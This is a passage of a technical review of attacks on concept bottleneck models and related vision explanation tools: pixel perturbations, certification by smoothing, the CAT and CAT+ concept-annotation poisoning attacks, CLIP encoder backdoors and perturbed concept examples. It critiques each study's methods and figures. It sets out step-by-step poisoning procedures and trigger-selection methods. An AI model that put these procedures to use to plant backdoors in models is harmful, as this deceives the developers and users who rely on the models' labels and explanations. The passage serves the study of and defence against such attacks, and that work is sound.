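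A usable version of the metric would take the smallest d over all other species, require every value to stay between 0 and 1, and assign misclassified birds a distance of zero. Sridhar lists concept accuracy among his measures but leaves it out of the results, and he should report it at each setting.

### From concept values to pixels

An attacker who can supply only a photograph has to change concept values through g. Sridhar illustrates two such pixel perturbations. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1 makes the undefended model classify a black-footed albatross as a least auklet, and noise with a budget of 0.4 makes it classify a sooty albatross as a Laysan albatross. The SPECTRA model's prediction doesn't change in either case.

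He gives no success rate over a test set, and two pictures aren't enough to estimate one. Both budgets are far above the common limit of 0.03. He mentions that attacks transferred to nonlinear label heads more than 85% of the time and between architectures 73% of the time, but doesn't describe either experiment. Neither figure measures whether SPECTRA resists pixel attacks.

Sridhar offers an argument based on Lipschitz continuity instead of such a test. A concept predictor is L-Lipschitz if a pixel change of length r never moves the concept values by more than L · r. Moving the concepts by a distance d therefore requires a pixel change of length at least d / L. This part of the argument is correct, but this bound protects the model only if L is small, and he does not estimate L.

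A change of one brightness level in every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour photograph has a length of about 1.5. Even if 14.30 were a true distance, the bound would rule out such a change only if L were below about 9.4. L is usually much larger in deep networks unless developers train them to keep it low, and SPECTRA does nothing to keep it low for g.

Sridhar's second result, that a longer move in concept space always needs a longer change in pixels, is false. Suppose a pixel change of length 1 can move curved beak by up to 0.5 and long tail by up to 0.05, using different pixels for each. Then L is 0.5. Lowering long tail by 0.1 takes a pixel change of length 2, but lowering curved beak by 0.4 takes only 0.8. By his theorem, the second change should be at least 0.6 longer than the first, but it is 1.2 shorter. An attacker will look for concepts that small pixel changes can move, but d treats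 all concepts as equally easy to move.

SPECTRA could therefore increase the true distance in concept space without making pixel attacks any harder. It could instead help against them, since a wider margin in f should be useful if g stays the same. An ordinary pixel attack on the 15-species models at λₛ = 0 and 0.083 would be a simple test.

### A stronger test with smaller gains

Robust CCT is a transformer that organises an image into a set of concept slots. On CUB it uses 108 annotated concepts, but unlike a strict CBM, it does not have to predict the label through a complete list of named concepts. Training perturbs both the image and the model's internal representation, and penalises sharp changes in the output.

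Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes a gradient-free one. This makes the evaluation much harder to fool than those of RCL and SPECTRA. The accuracy on birds was:

| Budget | Original CCT | Robust CCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.001 | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.003 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.005 | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Robust CCT gains up to five points of accuracy under attack and loses none on clean images. But a perturbation budget of 0.01 still defeats both CCT and Robust CCT completely, and this is a change of less than three brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, Robust CCT is less robust at every budget than an ordinary vision transformer, which has no concept slots, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.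 At a budget of 0.003, the ordinary transformer keeps 26.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 8.0% for Robust CCT.

These tests measure labels only, so they don't show whether Robust CCT's concept predictions are more stable under attack. Accuracy was highest when training used perturbations for the first 10% of epochs, and fell to 72.1% when they continued through the first 25%. RCL uses perturbed images throughout training. A shorter schedule might recover some of its lost accuracy, but it might also remove some of its protection.

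### Guarantees from smoothing

Randomized smoothing can rule out successful attacks up to a certain size, whereas adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. Zhang and colleagues use smoothing mainly to compare models, but they also find that it raises accuracy under gradient attacks, with larger gains against stronger ones. This held for both the CBM and the ordinary network, and for attacks on either the image generator's input or its concepts.

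Smoothing over concepts uses random flips instead of the usual noise. Each concept in the generator switches between present and absent with probability ρ, the classifier labels the resulting image, and the most frequent label over 1,000 trials becomes the smoothed label. If its lead is large enough, a theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that no set of up to Δ flips can change it. On generated birds, the CBM's certified Δ was about the same as the ordinary network's or smaller. Raising ρ can increase Δ but reduce accuracy.

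A longer concept list does not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues extended the 18 concepts of RIVAL-10 to 27 and then 36. At the largest number of flips, the label changed for 9.29% of images with the 27-concept CBM and 9.42% with the ordinary network. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%.

Those flips change the picture that the generator draws. In a CBM with hard concepts and a linear label head, a developer can compute an exact guarantee against flips in the reported list, without sampling. The toy bird's list of yes, yes, no, yes gives a score of 2.3. The most damaging single flip, removing curved beak, lowers the score by 2 points and leaves A ahead by 0.3. The most damaging pair, curved beak and white belly, lowers it by 3.5, which changes the label. The guarantee therefore covers any one wrong entry, but not every pair.

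The developer still needs to know how many entries a pixel perturbation can flip. Smoothing could be used for this too, by adding noise to the pixels and taking the most frequent yes or no for each concept. If an entry is "yes" with probability p under noise of strength σ, no pixel change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can flip it. If every entry has such a guarantee, the label of a hard CBM without a bypass has one too, because the label cannot change unless an entry does.

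However, the guarantee would be small. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, it covers pixel changes up to a length of 0.58. Changing every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 8 brightness levels gives a length of about 12, roughly twenty times that limit. Concepts whose noisy answers are nearly evenly split would have almost no guarantee, and the guarantee for the full list of concepts would be only as large as the one for its least certain concept.

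## Planting a backdoor through poisoned concept annotations

The attacks described so far alter the photographs given to a trained model. An attacker who can edit the training data can instead leave the photographs unchanged and falsify concept annotations and labels. CAT (concept-level backdoor attack) and its variant CAT+ work this way. Lai, Huang and colleagues described both attacks in *CAT* (2024), and Lai and colleagues published an expanded version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026.

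The main result is an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.01% on birds. The attack wrote the trigger directly into the concept layer, which someone who can only submit photographs could not do. The target species was also the second easiest for CAT+ among the 50 tested, and CAT+'s average ASR across all 50 is 34%.

### What the attacker changes

The attacker can read the whole training set but alters only a fraction of it, and has no control over the model's design or training. The poisoning goes as follows:

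1. Choose a target class and a number of trigger concepts (20 of 116 in the main bird experiments).
2. Choose the concepts and a fixed value for each. This is the trigger.
3. Pick training examples at random from the other classes, up to the injection rate.
4. In each one, overwrite the chosen annotations with the trigger and change the label to the target class. The image stays as it was.
5. Let the developer train the model as usual.

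Suppose the attacker of the toy model targets class B with a trigger of two concepts, striped wing and long tail, both set to yes. The attacker relabels a class A bird as class B and changes its annotations from yes, no, no, no to yes, yes, no, yes. A label head trained on enough of these poisoned examples could learn a weight of −0.5 for each trigger concept. A bird with a curved beak and a striped wing then scores 2.0 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, which is still A. Adding a long tail lowers the score to −0.2, which is B.

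A trigger of two concepts is a poor choice because the bird in the running example already has both, so the poisoned model would label it B without any attack. A longer trigger is less likely to appear by chance.

The standard split of CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species. An injection rate of 10% therefore gives the target species about 600 false examples, 20 for every real one. At 2%, there are still four false examples for every real one. A developer who counted the examples in each class would notice the attack immediately, although Lai and colleagues describe it as stealthy.

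These proportions also affect the majority vote that Koh and colleagues use to clean up the annotations. If the developer takes the vote after the poisoning, the photographs falsely labelled as the target species would form the majority, and the vote would add the trigger to the annotations of every genuine photograph of that species. Lai and colleagues skip the vote and keep each photograph's own annotations, so they did not test this.

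They also define a clean-label version, in which the attacker changes annotations only on real members of the target class and leaves the labels unchanged. Counting the examples in each class would not expose this version, and a crowdworker could at least attempt it. On CUB it could poison at most 0.5% of the training set, half the lowest rate they tested. Their experiments concentrate on the version with false labels.

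### How CAT chooses its trigger

CAT uses the concepts that are least predictive of the target class. To find them, the attacker collects every training example of that class and an equal number of randomly chosen examples from other classes, then fits a logistic regression that predicts from the concept annotations alone whether an example belongs to the target class. The attacker keeps the 20 concepts whose coefficients are closest to zero.

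Lai and colleagues reason that a model is less sensitive to changes in such concepts, which makes the changes harder to detect. A person may still notice them, because they would check whether the bird has a blue wing and would not see the coefficients.

The regression is also poorly constrained for CUB, because it estimates 116 coefficients from about 60 examples. A different random draw of other birds could produce quite a different trigger. The usual regularised fit gives a coefficient of exactly zero to any concept that is absent from all 60 birds, so the filter probably favours rare concepts.

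The attacker then sets all the trigger concepts to whichever value is less common in the dataset's annotations, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Most CUB annotations are "no", so the trigger sets 20 concepts to "yes". Many CUB attributes are alternatives for the same body part, so a poisoned annotation can give a bird several bill shapes at once.

### How CAT+ chooses its trigger

CAT+ replaces the regression with a greedy search, and each concept can get its own value. For every concept not yet in the trigger, the attacker tries both 0 and 1 and scores how strongly each setting is associated with the target class. The attacker adds the highest-scoring setting to the trigger, applies it to the data and repeats the search until the trigger is long enough. Choosing 20 concepts takes about 29 seconds, compared with less than two seconds for CAT.

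If p₀ is the target's share of the whole training set and p its share once the setting is in place, the printed score is

Z = (p − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p₀) / p]

With 200 equally common species, p₀ is 0.005. A setting that raises the share to 0.02 scores 0.02 × 0.015 / 0.004975, or about 0.06, and one that raises it to 0.05 scores about 0.45. The second rise is three times as large as the first, but its score is 7.5 times as large because the formula also multiplies by p.

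This looks like a slip in copying the standard z-statistic. *BITE* (2022), which plants trigger words in text classifiers with a very similar iterative search, gives that statistic as

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of examples that contain the word. The version for CAT+ has no square root, and p stands where n should be. Without n, the score ignores how much data lies behind a share. Take 6,000 photographs, 30 of them of the target species, and two invented concepts:

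| Concept | Photographs with it | Of the target species | p | Printed score | Standard z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill | 250 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 3.4 |
| Grey back | 3,000 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 3.9 |

The two formulas put these concepts in opposite orders. Whenever p is above p₀, the printed score ranks settings by p. Lai and colleagues also claim that a higher score always means a higher information gain, the amount of information a concept gives about the class. The table is a counterexample, because grey back carries about six times as much information as hooked bill.

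A bigger problem is that the pseudocode applies each setting to the whole dataset before computing p. If every bird has a hooked bill, the target's share among birds with hooked bills equals p₀, so the score is zero. The same happens for every candidate, and the search accepts only scores above zero, so it would never choose anything.

The experiments must have done something else. The code may count the forged examples under their new label. If the attacker forges 10% of the examples, the target share would then be about 69% for a concept that 5% of the other birds have, but only 18% for one that half of them have, so CAT+ would build its trigger from rare values. Alternatively, the code may use only birds that already have the setting, and the trigger would then be a list of values typical of the target species. Even an unpoisoned label head might assign that list to the target species.

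### From the annotations to the label head

The forged photographs carry no mark, so whether the label head f can learn the trigger depends on what f receives during training. No experiment seems to have compared the three training methods under this attack, so the analysis below is inferred from how each method works.

With independent training, f learns from the concept annotations. At 10% injection, these include about 600 lists that mark the same 20 concepts as present and are all labelled as the target species. Hardly any other list contains that combination. Lai and colleagues use a label head with a hidden layer of 512 units, which should easily learn such a rule for almost any 20 concepts and any target. The concept predictor g trains on photographs with the forged annotations but cannot distinguish them from the genuine ones. For a new bird with none of the trigger concepts, its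 best prediction for each is a probability of about 10%, so the user still sees "no".

With sequential training, f receives only g's outputs. For a photograph with forged annotations, g should produce nearly the same values as for a correctly annotated photograph of the same kind of bird. Then f is trained on an ordinary bird's values with a wrong label, which teaches it nothing about the trigger. However, a large network can memorise individual training images, and if g outputs the trigger for those with forged annotations, f can learn it. Lai and colleagues use random crops, flips and colour changes, which make memorising harder.

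Joint training also feeds g's outputs to f, but it lets the label loss change g. Both losses fall when g outputs the trigger for photographs it has memorised, so the backdoor is more likely to work than under sequential training. However, the label loss would fall just as much if g marked those photographs with small shifts in other soft values. Then f would learn to respond to those shifts, and an attacker who wrote in the trigger would gain little.

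Lai and colleagues say they use joint training, with a weight of 0.5 on the concept loss, but their formulas apply f directly to the annotation lists, as independent training would. The training code would show which method they used, but the project page they put up during peer review listed the code as "coming soon". Anyone with the trained model could also check what g outputs for the forged training photographs.

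### Success rates with the trigger written in

Lai and colleagues measured each ASR by running g on test images from outside the target class, overwriting the chosen entries of its output with the trigger, and passing the result to f.

In the table below, the target class is the first class in each dataset. The trigger consists of 20 of the 116 concepts in CUB and 17 of the 85 in AwA (animals).

| Dataset | Injection rate | Random choice: ASR, trigger written in | CAT: ASR, trigger written in | CAT+: ASR, trigger written in |
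|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 0.36% | 24.36% | 77.65% |
| CUB | 5% | 1.27% | 35.90% | 87.51% |
| CUB | 10% | 5.78% | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| AwA | 2% | 1.58% | 31.43% | 25.32% |
| AwA | 5% | 2.76% | 50.03% | 45.37% |
| AwA | 10% | 8.96% | 64.80% | 65.32% |

CAT+ is far ahead of CAT on this bird species but no better on this animal. The poisoned models also lose accuracy on clean images:

| Dataset | Injection rate | No attack | Random choice | CAT | CAT+ |
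|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 80.70% | 79.22% | 80.39% | 80.26% |
| CUB | 5% | 80.70% | 76.86% | 78.22% | 78.82% |
| CUB | 10% | 80.70% | 73.13% | 75.03% | 75.53% |
| AwA | 2% | 84.68% | 80.42% | 83.00% | 82.87% |
| AwA | 5% | 84.68% | 77.88% | 80.87% | 80.62% |
| AwA | 10% | 84.68% | 72.54% | 76.13% | 76.99% |

A developer with no clean model for comparison might not notice a five-point drop in accuracy. The false labels probably cause most of the drop, because a trigger of only two concepts lowers accuracy as much. At 10% injection on birds, the two-concept trigger reduces accuracy to 74.56% with CAT and 74.27% with CAT+. Random choice lowers accuracy by a further two to four points at that rate, although it relabels the same number of images, and Lai and colleagues don't explain why.

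The CAT paper takes the failure of random choice as proof that its selection of concepts is the critical component. It also compares two other ways of choosing 20 bird concepts at 10% injection, again writing the trigger into the concept layer. Choosing the concepts that vary most across the training set gave an ASR of 12.65%, while choosing those with the largest gradient on the target-class loss gave 76.45%, with a clean accuracy of 73.90%. The gradient method selects concepts that strongly influence the prediction and CAT selects those with little influence, yet the gradient method's ASR is 17 points higher. Choosing concepts carefully clearly helps, but these results contradict CAT's reason for choosing irrelevant ones.

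### How much of this is a backdoor?

The experiments lack an important control, which is to write the same trigger into an unpoisoned model. The row for the unpoisoned bird model gives no ASR. If CAT+ picks concept values typical of the target species, part of its success would come from values that lead even an unpoisoned label head to predict that species. Poisoning must contribute something, since the ASR of CAT+ with the trigger written in rises from 57.70% at 1% injection to 93.01% at 10%, but the ASR at 0% is unknown.

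The results for different trigger lengths make this more than a formality. With CAT+ at 10% injection and the trigger written in, the bird results were:

| Trigger concepts | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 26.65% | 42.45% | 63.72% | 50.78% | 64.40% | 39.37% | 66.69% | 93.01% | 90.65% |

A greedy search only adds concepts, so the 15-concept trigger should contain the whole 12-concept trigger. Adding the three concepts cut the ASR by 25 points, and a similar dip appears at all six injection rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If f had learned the trigger as a single pattern, extra concepts should not have lowered the ASR. Each concept also seems to push the prediction towards or away from the target on its own.

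A second control would be the share of ordinary test birds that the poisoned model assigns to the target without a trigger. About one training example in ten carries the target label after poisoning, so the model would assign some birds to the target anyway. Such assignments could account for most of the 5.78% for random choice.

These results also fit the stated joint training better than training the label head on the annotations. A head trained that way should have learned 20 random concepts nearly as well as 20 selected ones, because either way it receives 600 lists with the same unusual entries. But choosing the concepts at random failed almost completely.

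The experiment with another backbone supports the same conclusion. Lai and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, an image network built on the architecture common in language models, and attacked it with CAT+ using 20 concepts. With the trigger written into the concept layer, the ASR was 48.47% at 2% injection, 60.27% at 5% and 72.05% at 10%. Clean accuracy at 10% injection was 81.48%, down from 87.30%.

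They conclude that the attack doesn't depend on the backbone, because it exploits the label head, f. But the attack success rate fell by 21 points when the backbone changed, even though writing the trigger directly into the concepts at test time bypasses much of the concept predictor, g. If f had learned the trigger from the annotations, changing the backbone should have made little difference. The fall suggests that the poison reached f through g, though with only one run per setting, some of the fall could be run-to-run variation.

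### The choice of target

Lai and colleagues repeated the bird attack on every fourth species, 50 in all, with 20 concepts and 10% injection. They wrote the trigger into the concept layer here too. Their results work out as follows:

| ASR over 50 target species, trigger written in | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| Median | 32.7% | 22.8% |
| Highest | 90.61% | 95.11% |
| Lowest | 0.24% | 0.03% |
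| Targets with an ASR below 10% | 15 | 13 |

CAT+ beats CAT on 26 of the 50 species and loses on the other 24. Its large lead in the main results comes from targeting species 0, where it happens to do very well. On species 144, CAT has an attack success rate of 90.61% and CAT+ only 9.94%, while on species 148 CAT gets 0.36% and CAT+ 76.79%. Clean accuracy stays at 74 to 76% for all 50 targets, so the failed attacks lowered it about as much as the successful ones.

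An attacker with the training data could train a private copy of the model, try both methods and keep the better trigger. This would raise the mean ASR to about 47%, again measured with the trigger written in. An attacker who doesn't mind which species the model predicts could pick an easy target, but one who needs a particular false label can't count on either method.

Lai and colleagues suggest that sparse concept lists and similarity between classes explain the variation, but they don't test either idea. Large differences between targets are hard to explain if the label head learned the trigger directly from the annotations, since that route should work for nearly any target.

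### Errors in the published results

Some of the numbers in the two versions can't be right, or contradict each other. The success rates in this list also come from writing the trigger into the concept layer.

- For CUB at 5% injection with 20 concepts, the main results give an ASR of 35.90% for CAT and 87.51% for CAT+. The defence experiments give 44.66% and 89.68% for the same settings.
- Clean accuracy for CAT with five concepts is 78.92% at 10% injection, higher than the 76.94% at 7%. Nearly all the other values at 10% are close to 75%, so 74.92% may be the intended figure.
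- A theoretical bound limits the accuracy lost to the trigger to the injection rate times an average drop, which at 10% injection means at most ten points. With an ASR of 93.01%, no more than 7% of the birds can keep their correct label, a loss of over 60 points. The derivation uses the share of poisoned training examples, when every test bird in this experiment has the trigger.
- The version that Lai and colleagues posted in 2024 requires the model to give the same label with and without the trigger, which would rule out a backdoor. Its list of clean accuracies for AwA is largely made up of success rates and contains one entry of 2532.0. The 2026 version corrects both.

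There are more errors in the results for the Large-scale Attribute Dataset (LAD), which has 78,017 images and which Lai and colleagues used for further tests. The text reports that CAT+ reaches an ASR of 93.82% on animals and 84.56% on electronics when the trigger is inserted. In the tables, both figures are for fruit, under a caption that names CAT. The best CAT+ results listed at that injection rate are 79.67% for animals and 75.52% for electronics, and CAT does better on electronics, with 81.76%. For CAT+ with two trigger concepts at 2% injection, the electronics figures are identical to those for vehicles, and the clean accuracy of 83.96% is six points above that of the unpoisoned electronics model.

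### Do finer concepts enlarge the attack surface?

Lai and colleagues infer from the attack success rates of 93.01% on birds and 65.32% on animals that fine-grained explanations may make a model easier to attack. They argue that a long, detailed list gives the attacker more concepts to alter without disturbing the clean task, while a single change to a coarse list affects predictions more widely. They give the list sizes as 312 concepts for birds and 85 for animals, but the bird model they attacked has only 116, so the real difference is much smaller.

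The comparison also depends on the method and the target. With CAT, AwA has the higher ASR at all three injection rates. With CAT+ and a different target animal, the ASR on AwA is 79.13% at 10% injection, again with the trigger written in. Both AwA results are well above the 34.0% that CAT+ averages over the 50 bird species. Clean accuracy doesn't support the argument about coarse lists either, because at 10% injection the AwA model's clean accuracy is 77.04% when CAT+ alters two concepts and 76.99% when it alters 17.

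The LAD results are a better test, because each of the four subsets they attacked has 50 classes and annotations from the same source. These are the highest success rates at 10% injection for any trigger length and either method:

| LAD subset | Concepts | Highest ASR, trigger written in |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 58 | 96.69% |
| Electronics | 75 | 81.76% |
| Vehicles | 81 | 90.57% |
| Animals | 123 | 79.67% |

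The claim predicts the reverse of these results, in which the shortest list has the highest ASR and the longest has the lowest. Four subsets with one target each are too few to establish the opposite rule, and Lai and colleagues did not run both methods on fruit and vehicles. Some of the annotations are also random. LAD has annotations for only 20 images per class, and Lai and colleagues filled in the rest using each concept's class average as its probability. If 12 of the 20 annotated apples were red, each remaining apple would have a 60% chance of being marked red, whatever its colour.

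To test the claim properly, researchers could train models on the same bird photographs with 30, 60 and 116 concepts, poison the same share of examples for each model, and average the results over many target species. The trigger should cover the same proportion of each model's concepts, and researchers should also test every trigger on an unpoisoned model.

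## Attacks through pretrained encoders and concept examples

Developers of many newer concept models start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and define the concepts using example images or text. These models have no annotations to poison, but an attacker can target the encoder or the examples instead. Nobody seems to have carried out either attack on a complete concept model, so the evidence comes from attacks on encoders and on other explanation tools.

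### Concepts without annotations

A post-hoc CBM learns each concept from a small set of images. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a backdoor attack on CLIP, explains the usual procedure. The developer collects 50 images that show the concept and 50 that do not, computes their embeddings and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, v. An image with embedding e then gets the concept value (e · v) / ‖v‖², and the label head learns from these values.

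Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that rises with striped wings and one that rises with curved beaks. A simple way to get a direction for striped wing is to subtract the average embedding of the other images from the average embedding of the examples. If the striped-wing examples average (1, 0.5) and the other images average (0, 0.5), the direction is (1, 0). A plain-winged bird with a curved beak and an embedding of (0.2, 0.9) gets a value of 0.2 for striped wing.

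To build a label-free CBM, a developer has a language model propose a list of concepts, filters the list, and uses CLIP to score every training image against each remaining concept. CLIP can do this because it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts more similar embeddings than mismatched ones, as *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen et al., 2026) explains. The developer then trains a concept layer on top of a backbone network to reproduce CLIP's scores, drops the concepts that the layer reproduces badly, and trains a label head on the rest.

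In a post-hoc model, the encoder processes both the developer's examples and every image that a user submits, so a backdoor in it can act during both development and use. In a label-free model with a separate backbone, CLIP processes only the training images. A CLIP backdoor triggered by a small patch would therefore have no effect unless the attacker also added the patch to those images. A trigger that occurs naturally in photographs could distort the scores without this step.

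### Poisoning the encoder

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes how an attacker can poison CLIP during pretraining. The attacker adds a visual trigger to a small share of the images and gives them captions that describe the target. CLIP then learns to embed any image with the trigger closer to those captions. The target is normally a class, but an attacker could presumably use "striped wing" as the caption to raise the value of that concept.

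Developers usually keep the encoder frozen, which would leave the backdoor intact. Even retraining the encoder on clean data may not remove the backdoor. *BadCLIP* (2024) presents a trigger optimised to survive such retraining, and reports a 45.3% improvement in attack success rate over the leading earlier attacks.

Hu and colleagues do without an added trigger. They use a concept that is already in the image:

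1. Choose a trigger concept, such as "engine", and a target class.
2. Score every training image for the trigger concept, using a concept direction or a CBM.
3. Relabel the 1% of images with the highest scores as the target class, leaving the images unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the last nine layers of CLIP's image encoder together with a new classification head.

The attacker controls the whole training process, so the plausible attacker is someone who publishes a finished model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, step 3 relabels 500 of the 50,000 training images. (An appendix gives the poisoning rate as 99%, which probably refers to the percentile used as the cut-off. A model trained on 99% false labels could not have kept the clean accuracy below.)

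The main results cover ten trigger concepts per dataset:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 96.4–97.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 83.6–85.1% | 93.5–96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 76.6% | 73.7–76.2% | 90.0–93.6% |

On CIFAR-10, relabelling only 0.1% of the images still gave an ASR of 100% for each of the three concepts tested.

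Some of this success may not come from a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, "airplane" is both the target class and one of the trigger concepts. The images that score highest for that concept are presumably mostly airplanes, so relabelling them as airplanes changes little, and an unpoisoned model would give most of them the same label. Hu and colleagues report no ASR for an unpoisoned model, and they don't say whether they left real airplanes out of the test.

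Other triggers on CIFAR-10 include "oven" and "cushion", which also had an ASR of 100% even though the dataset's classes are all animals and vehicles. The model must have learned whatever the images with high "oven" scores have in common, which could be a colour or a background. A photograph of an actual oven might therefore not activate the backdoor.

### Defences against the concept trigger

Hu and colleagues tested five defences. One shrinks and pads the image, one rebuilds it with a second network, and one looks for predictions that change with scale. The other two retrain the model on clean data or make it unlearn suspicious examples. For comparison, the last column gives results for BadNets, an older attack that uses a small patch of black or white pixels as its trigger:

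| Dataset | Concept trigger: ASR before | Concept trigger: ASR after | BadNets: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.2–100% | 0–2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.4% | 90.8–94.3% | 0–3.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 93.6% | 80.6–92.7% | 0–2.7% |

The CIFAR-10 row is weak evidence that the attack survives the defences. Its clean accuracy and ASR before the defences are exactly those of the "airplane" trigger, so the attack may seem to survive only because the defended model still recognises airplanes. The other two rows match the triggers "back" and "horse" and are more convincing, though Hu and colleagues don't name the target classes.

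It makes sense that defences designed to disrupt an added pattern would miss an object that belongs in the picture. Two detectors that search for small trigger patches did no better, with one flagging a single poisoned model out of ten and the other flagging none.

A natural trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary users who submit images containing it also activate the backdoor. A developer who measured accuracy separately for images with each concept might notice the errors.

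### Would the backdoor survive in a bottleneck?

Hu and colleagues used concept models only to select images for relabelling. Their poisoned model has no concept bottleneck and predicts the class directly from the encoder's embedding. A CBM developer would replace the attacker's classification head with a label head trained on clean data, which could remove part of the backdoor.

Some of the backdoor would probably remain in the encoder. The attack success rate came close to 100% only when the attacker fine-tuned more than six of the encoder's layers, which suggests that the attack depends on changing the embedding as well as the head.

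In a preliminary experiment with BadNets, Hu and colleagues listed the five concepts most closely associated with each of four attention heads in CLIP's image encoder. In a clean encoder, adding the trigger patch changed at most one concept per head. In a poisoned encoder, it replaced all five concepts in two heads, four in a third, and none in the fourth. A bottleneck on such an encoder might well receive distorted concept values, so that the user would see false concepts as well as a false label. This evidence is indirect because the experiment examined parts of the encoder, not the output of a CBM.

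*Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers* reports that concrete and abstract visual concepts can activate a backdoor in models that follow instructions about images. These models have no concept bottleneck.

### Perturbing the images that define a concept

An attacker can also alter the example images instead of the encoder. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2023) calls these images a single point of failure, because a few dozen of them determine how a tool interprets every later input.

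The attacks targeted two tools that explain an existing network. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a class's score rises when an image's internal representation moves slightly in a concept's direction. For a network that recognises zebras, moving towards "striped" should raise the score for zebra. Faceted feature visualisation generates pictures of what a neuron responds to, using a concept's direction to steer them.

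The attack perturbs each example image x by solving

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − μ‖, with no pixel changed by more than ε

where h gives the network's internal representation and μ is the average representation of a set of other images. If those images are unrelated to the concept, the attack makes the concept look unimportant. If they show a different concept, the first concept takes on the second one's role. Brown and Kvinge used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

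To make a concept look unimportant, they perturbed 40 example images and computed μ from 1,000 unrelated ones. They repeated each measurement 70 times, each time using a different set of 50 random images as the non-examples. In an ImageNet network, the attack lowered the importance of "scaly" for several kinds of snake, though at one layer the score for green snakes barely changed. It also substantially changed the scores of three concepts in a network trained on bird photographs. When they instead moved "corgi", "dumbbell" and "bubbly" towards "honeycombed", all three appeared more important for recognising honeycombs. They show these results only in graphs and give no overall success rate.

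The visualisation results have numbers, but these suggest that much of the damage does not require an attack. Brown and Kvinge measured how different two sets of pictures look, with larger values meaning a greater difference:

| Examples used | Distance from first clean run | Distance from second clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples, other run | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Examples with random noise | 1.21 | 1.14 |
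| Attacked examples | 1.39 | 1.34 |

Random noise produced most of the attack's effect. The pictures from noisy and attacked examples were only 0.36 apart, not much more than those from the two clean runs. For this tool, the attack seems to add little to the effect of noise. Brown and Kvinge say noise also affects TCAV, and conclude that such tools are brittle even without an attacker.

The attack also transferred between architectures. They computed perturbations for the "striped" images on InceptionV1, then used those images to explain two other networks' predictions of "zebra". The scores fell significantly in all three tested layers of MobileNetV2 and in four of the five tested blocks of a vision transformer. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the developer's network. (The caption to their graph claims success in every block, but the text makes an exception for the transformer's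 block 4.)

### What this means for post-hoc models

Post-hoc CBMs use the same kind of concept direction. In the two-number example, suppose the attacker perturbs the striped-wing examples until they average (0, 1), where plain-winged birds with curved beaks lie. The direction becomes (0, 0.5), so the "striped wing" concept now detects curved beaks. The plain-winged bird's value for this concept rises from 0.2 to 1.8.

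A false concept direction in TCAV gives a wrong description of the network but leaves its predictions unchanged, whereas in a post-hoc CBM it also changes the label head's inputs. The developer normally trains the label head after computing the directions, so if the "striped wing" direction responds to beaks, the label head can learn to use it as a beak detector. The labels could then remain accurate while the explanation is wrong for almost every bird.

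No published study seems to have tested this. Doing so would take few resources and could be done by perturbing the example images for a few bird concepts, building the model as usual, and comparing both its concept values and its labels with the true annotations. Given the visualisation results, the experiment should include random noise as a control.

The direction can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors*. If all of these images in the running example have straight beaks and average (0, 0), the direction becomes (1, 0.5), and the plain-winged bird's value rises to 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the model now predicts a striped wing, even though the attacker has changed no pixels and every image is in the correct group. Schnoor and colleagues manipulate a concept's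 direction inside a network to demonstrate the risk, but they show only how the scores shift and give no success rate.

*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) proposes perturbing both groups of images before fitting the direction, to make the direction more robust. The paper predates Brown and Kvinge's attack, so its method was not designed to counter it.

### Labelled concepts compared with prototypes

Prototype networks, like CBMs, are designed to explain their own predictions. They classify an image by how closely its parts match stored examples, called prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attack these networks in two ways and argue that CBMs should be harder to manipulate.

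The first attack replaces the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of car photographs and then fine-tunes the model. The best of the three models identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the attack. Its explanations matched birds' body parts to car parts.

The second attack plants a backdoor, triggered by a small patch, in networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. One version changes the prediction but keeps the explanation close to the original. It changed the predictions for 75 to 91% of images with the patch, depending on the network and dataset. Another version also lets the explanation change, so that it can give misleading evidence for the new prediction. It succeeded on 78 to 97% of these images.

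Baniecki and Biecek argue that an attacker could not swap a CBM's concepts in the same way, because training ties them to annotations. They expect backdoors to be easier to find, since a person can compare a named concept with the image. They tested neither claim. They also write that no work on backdoor attacks against CBMs existed, although Lai and colleagues had posted theirs in 2024.

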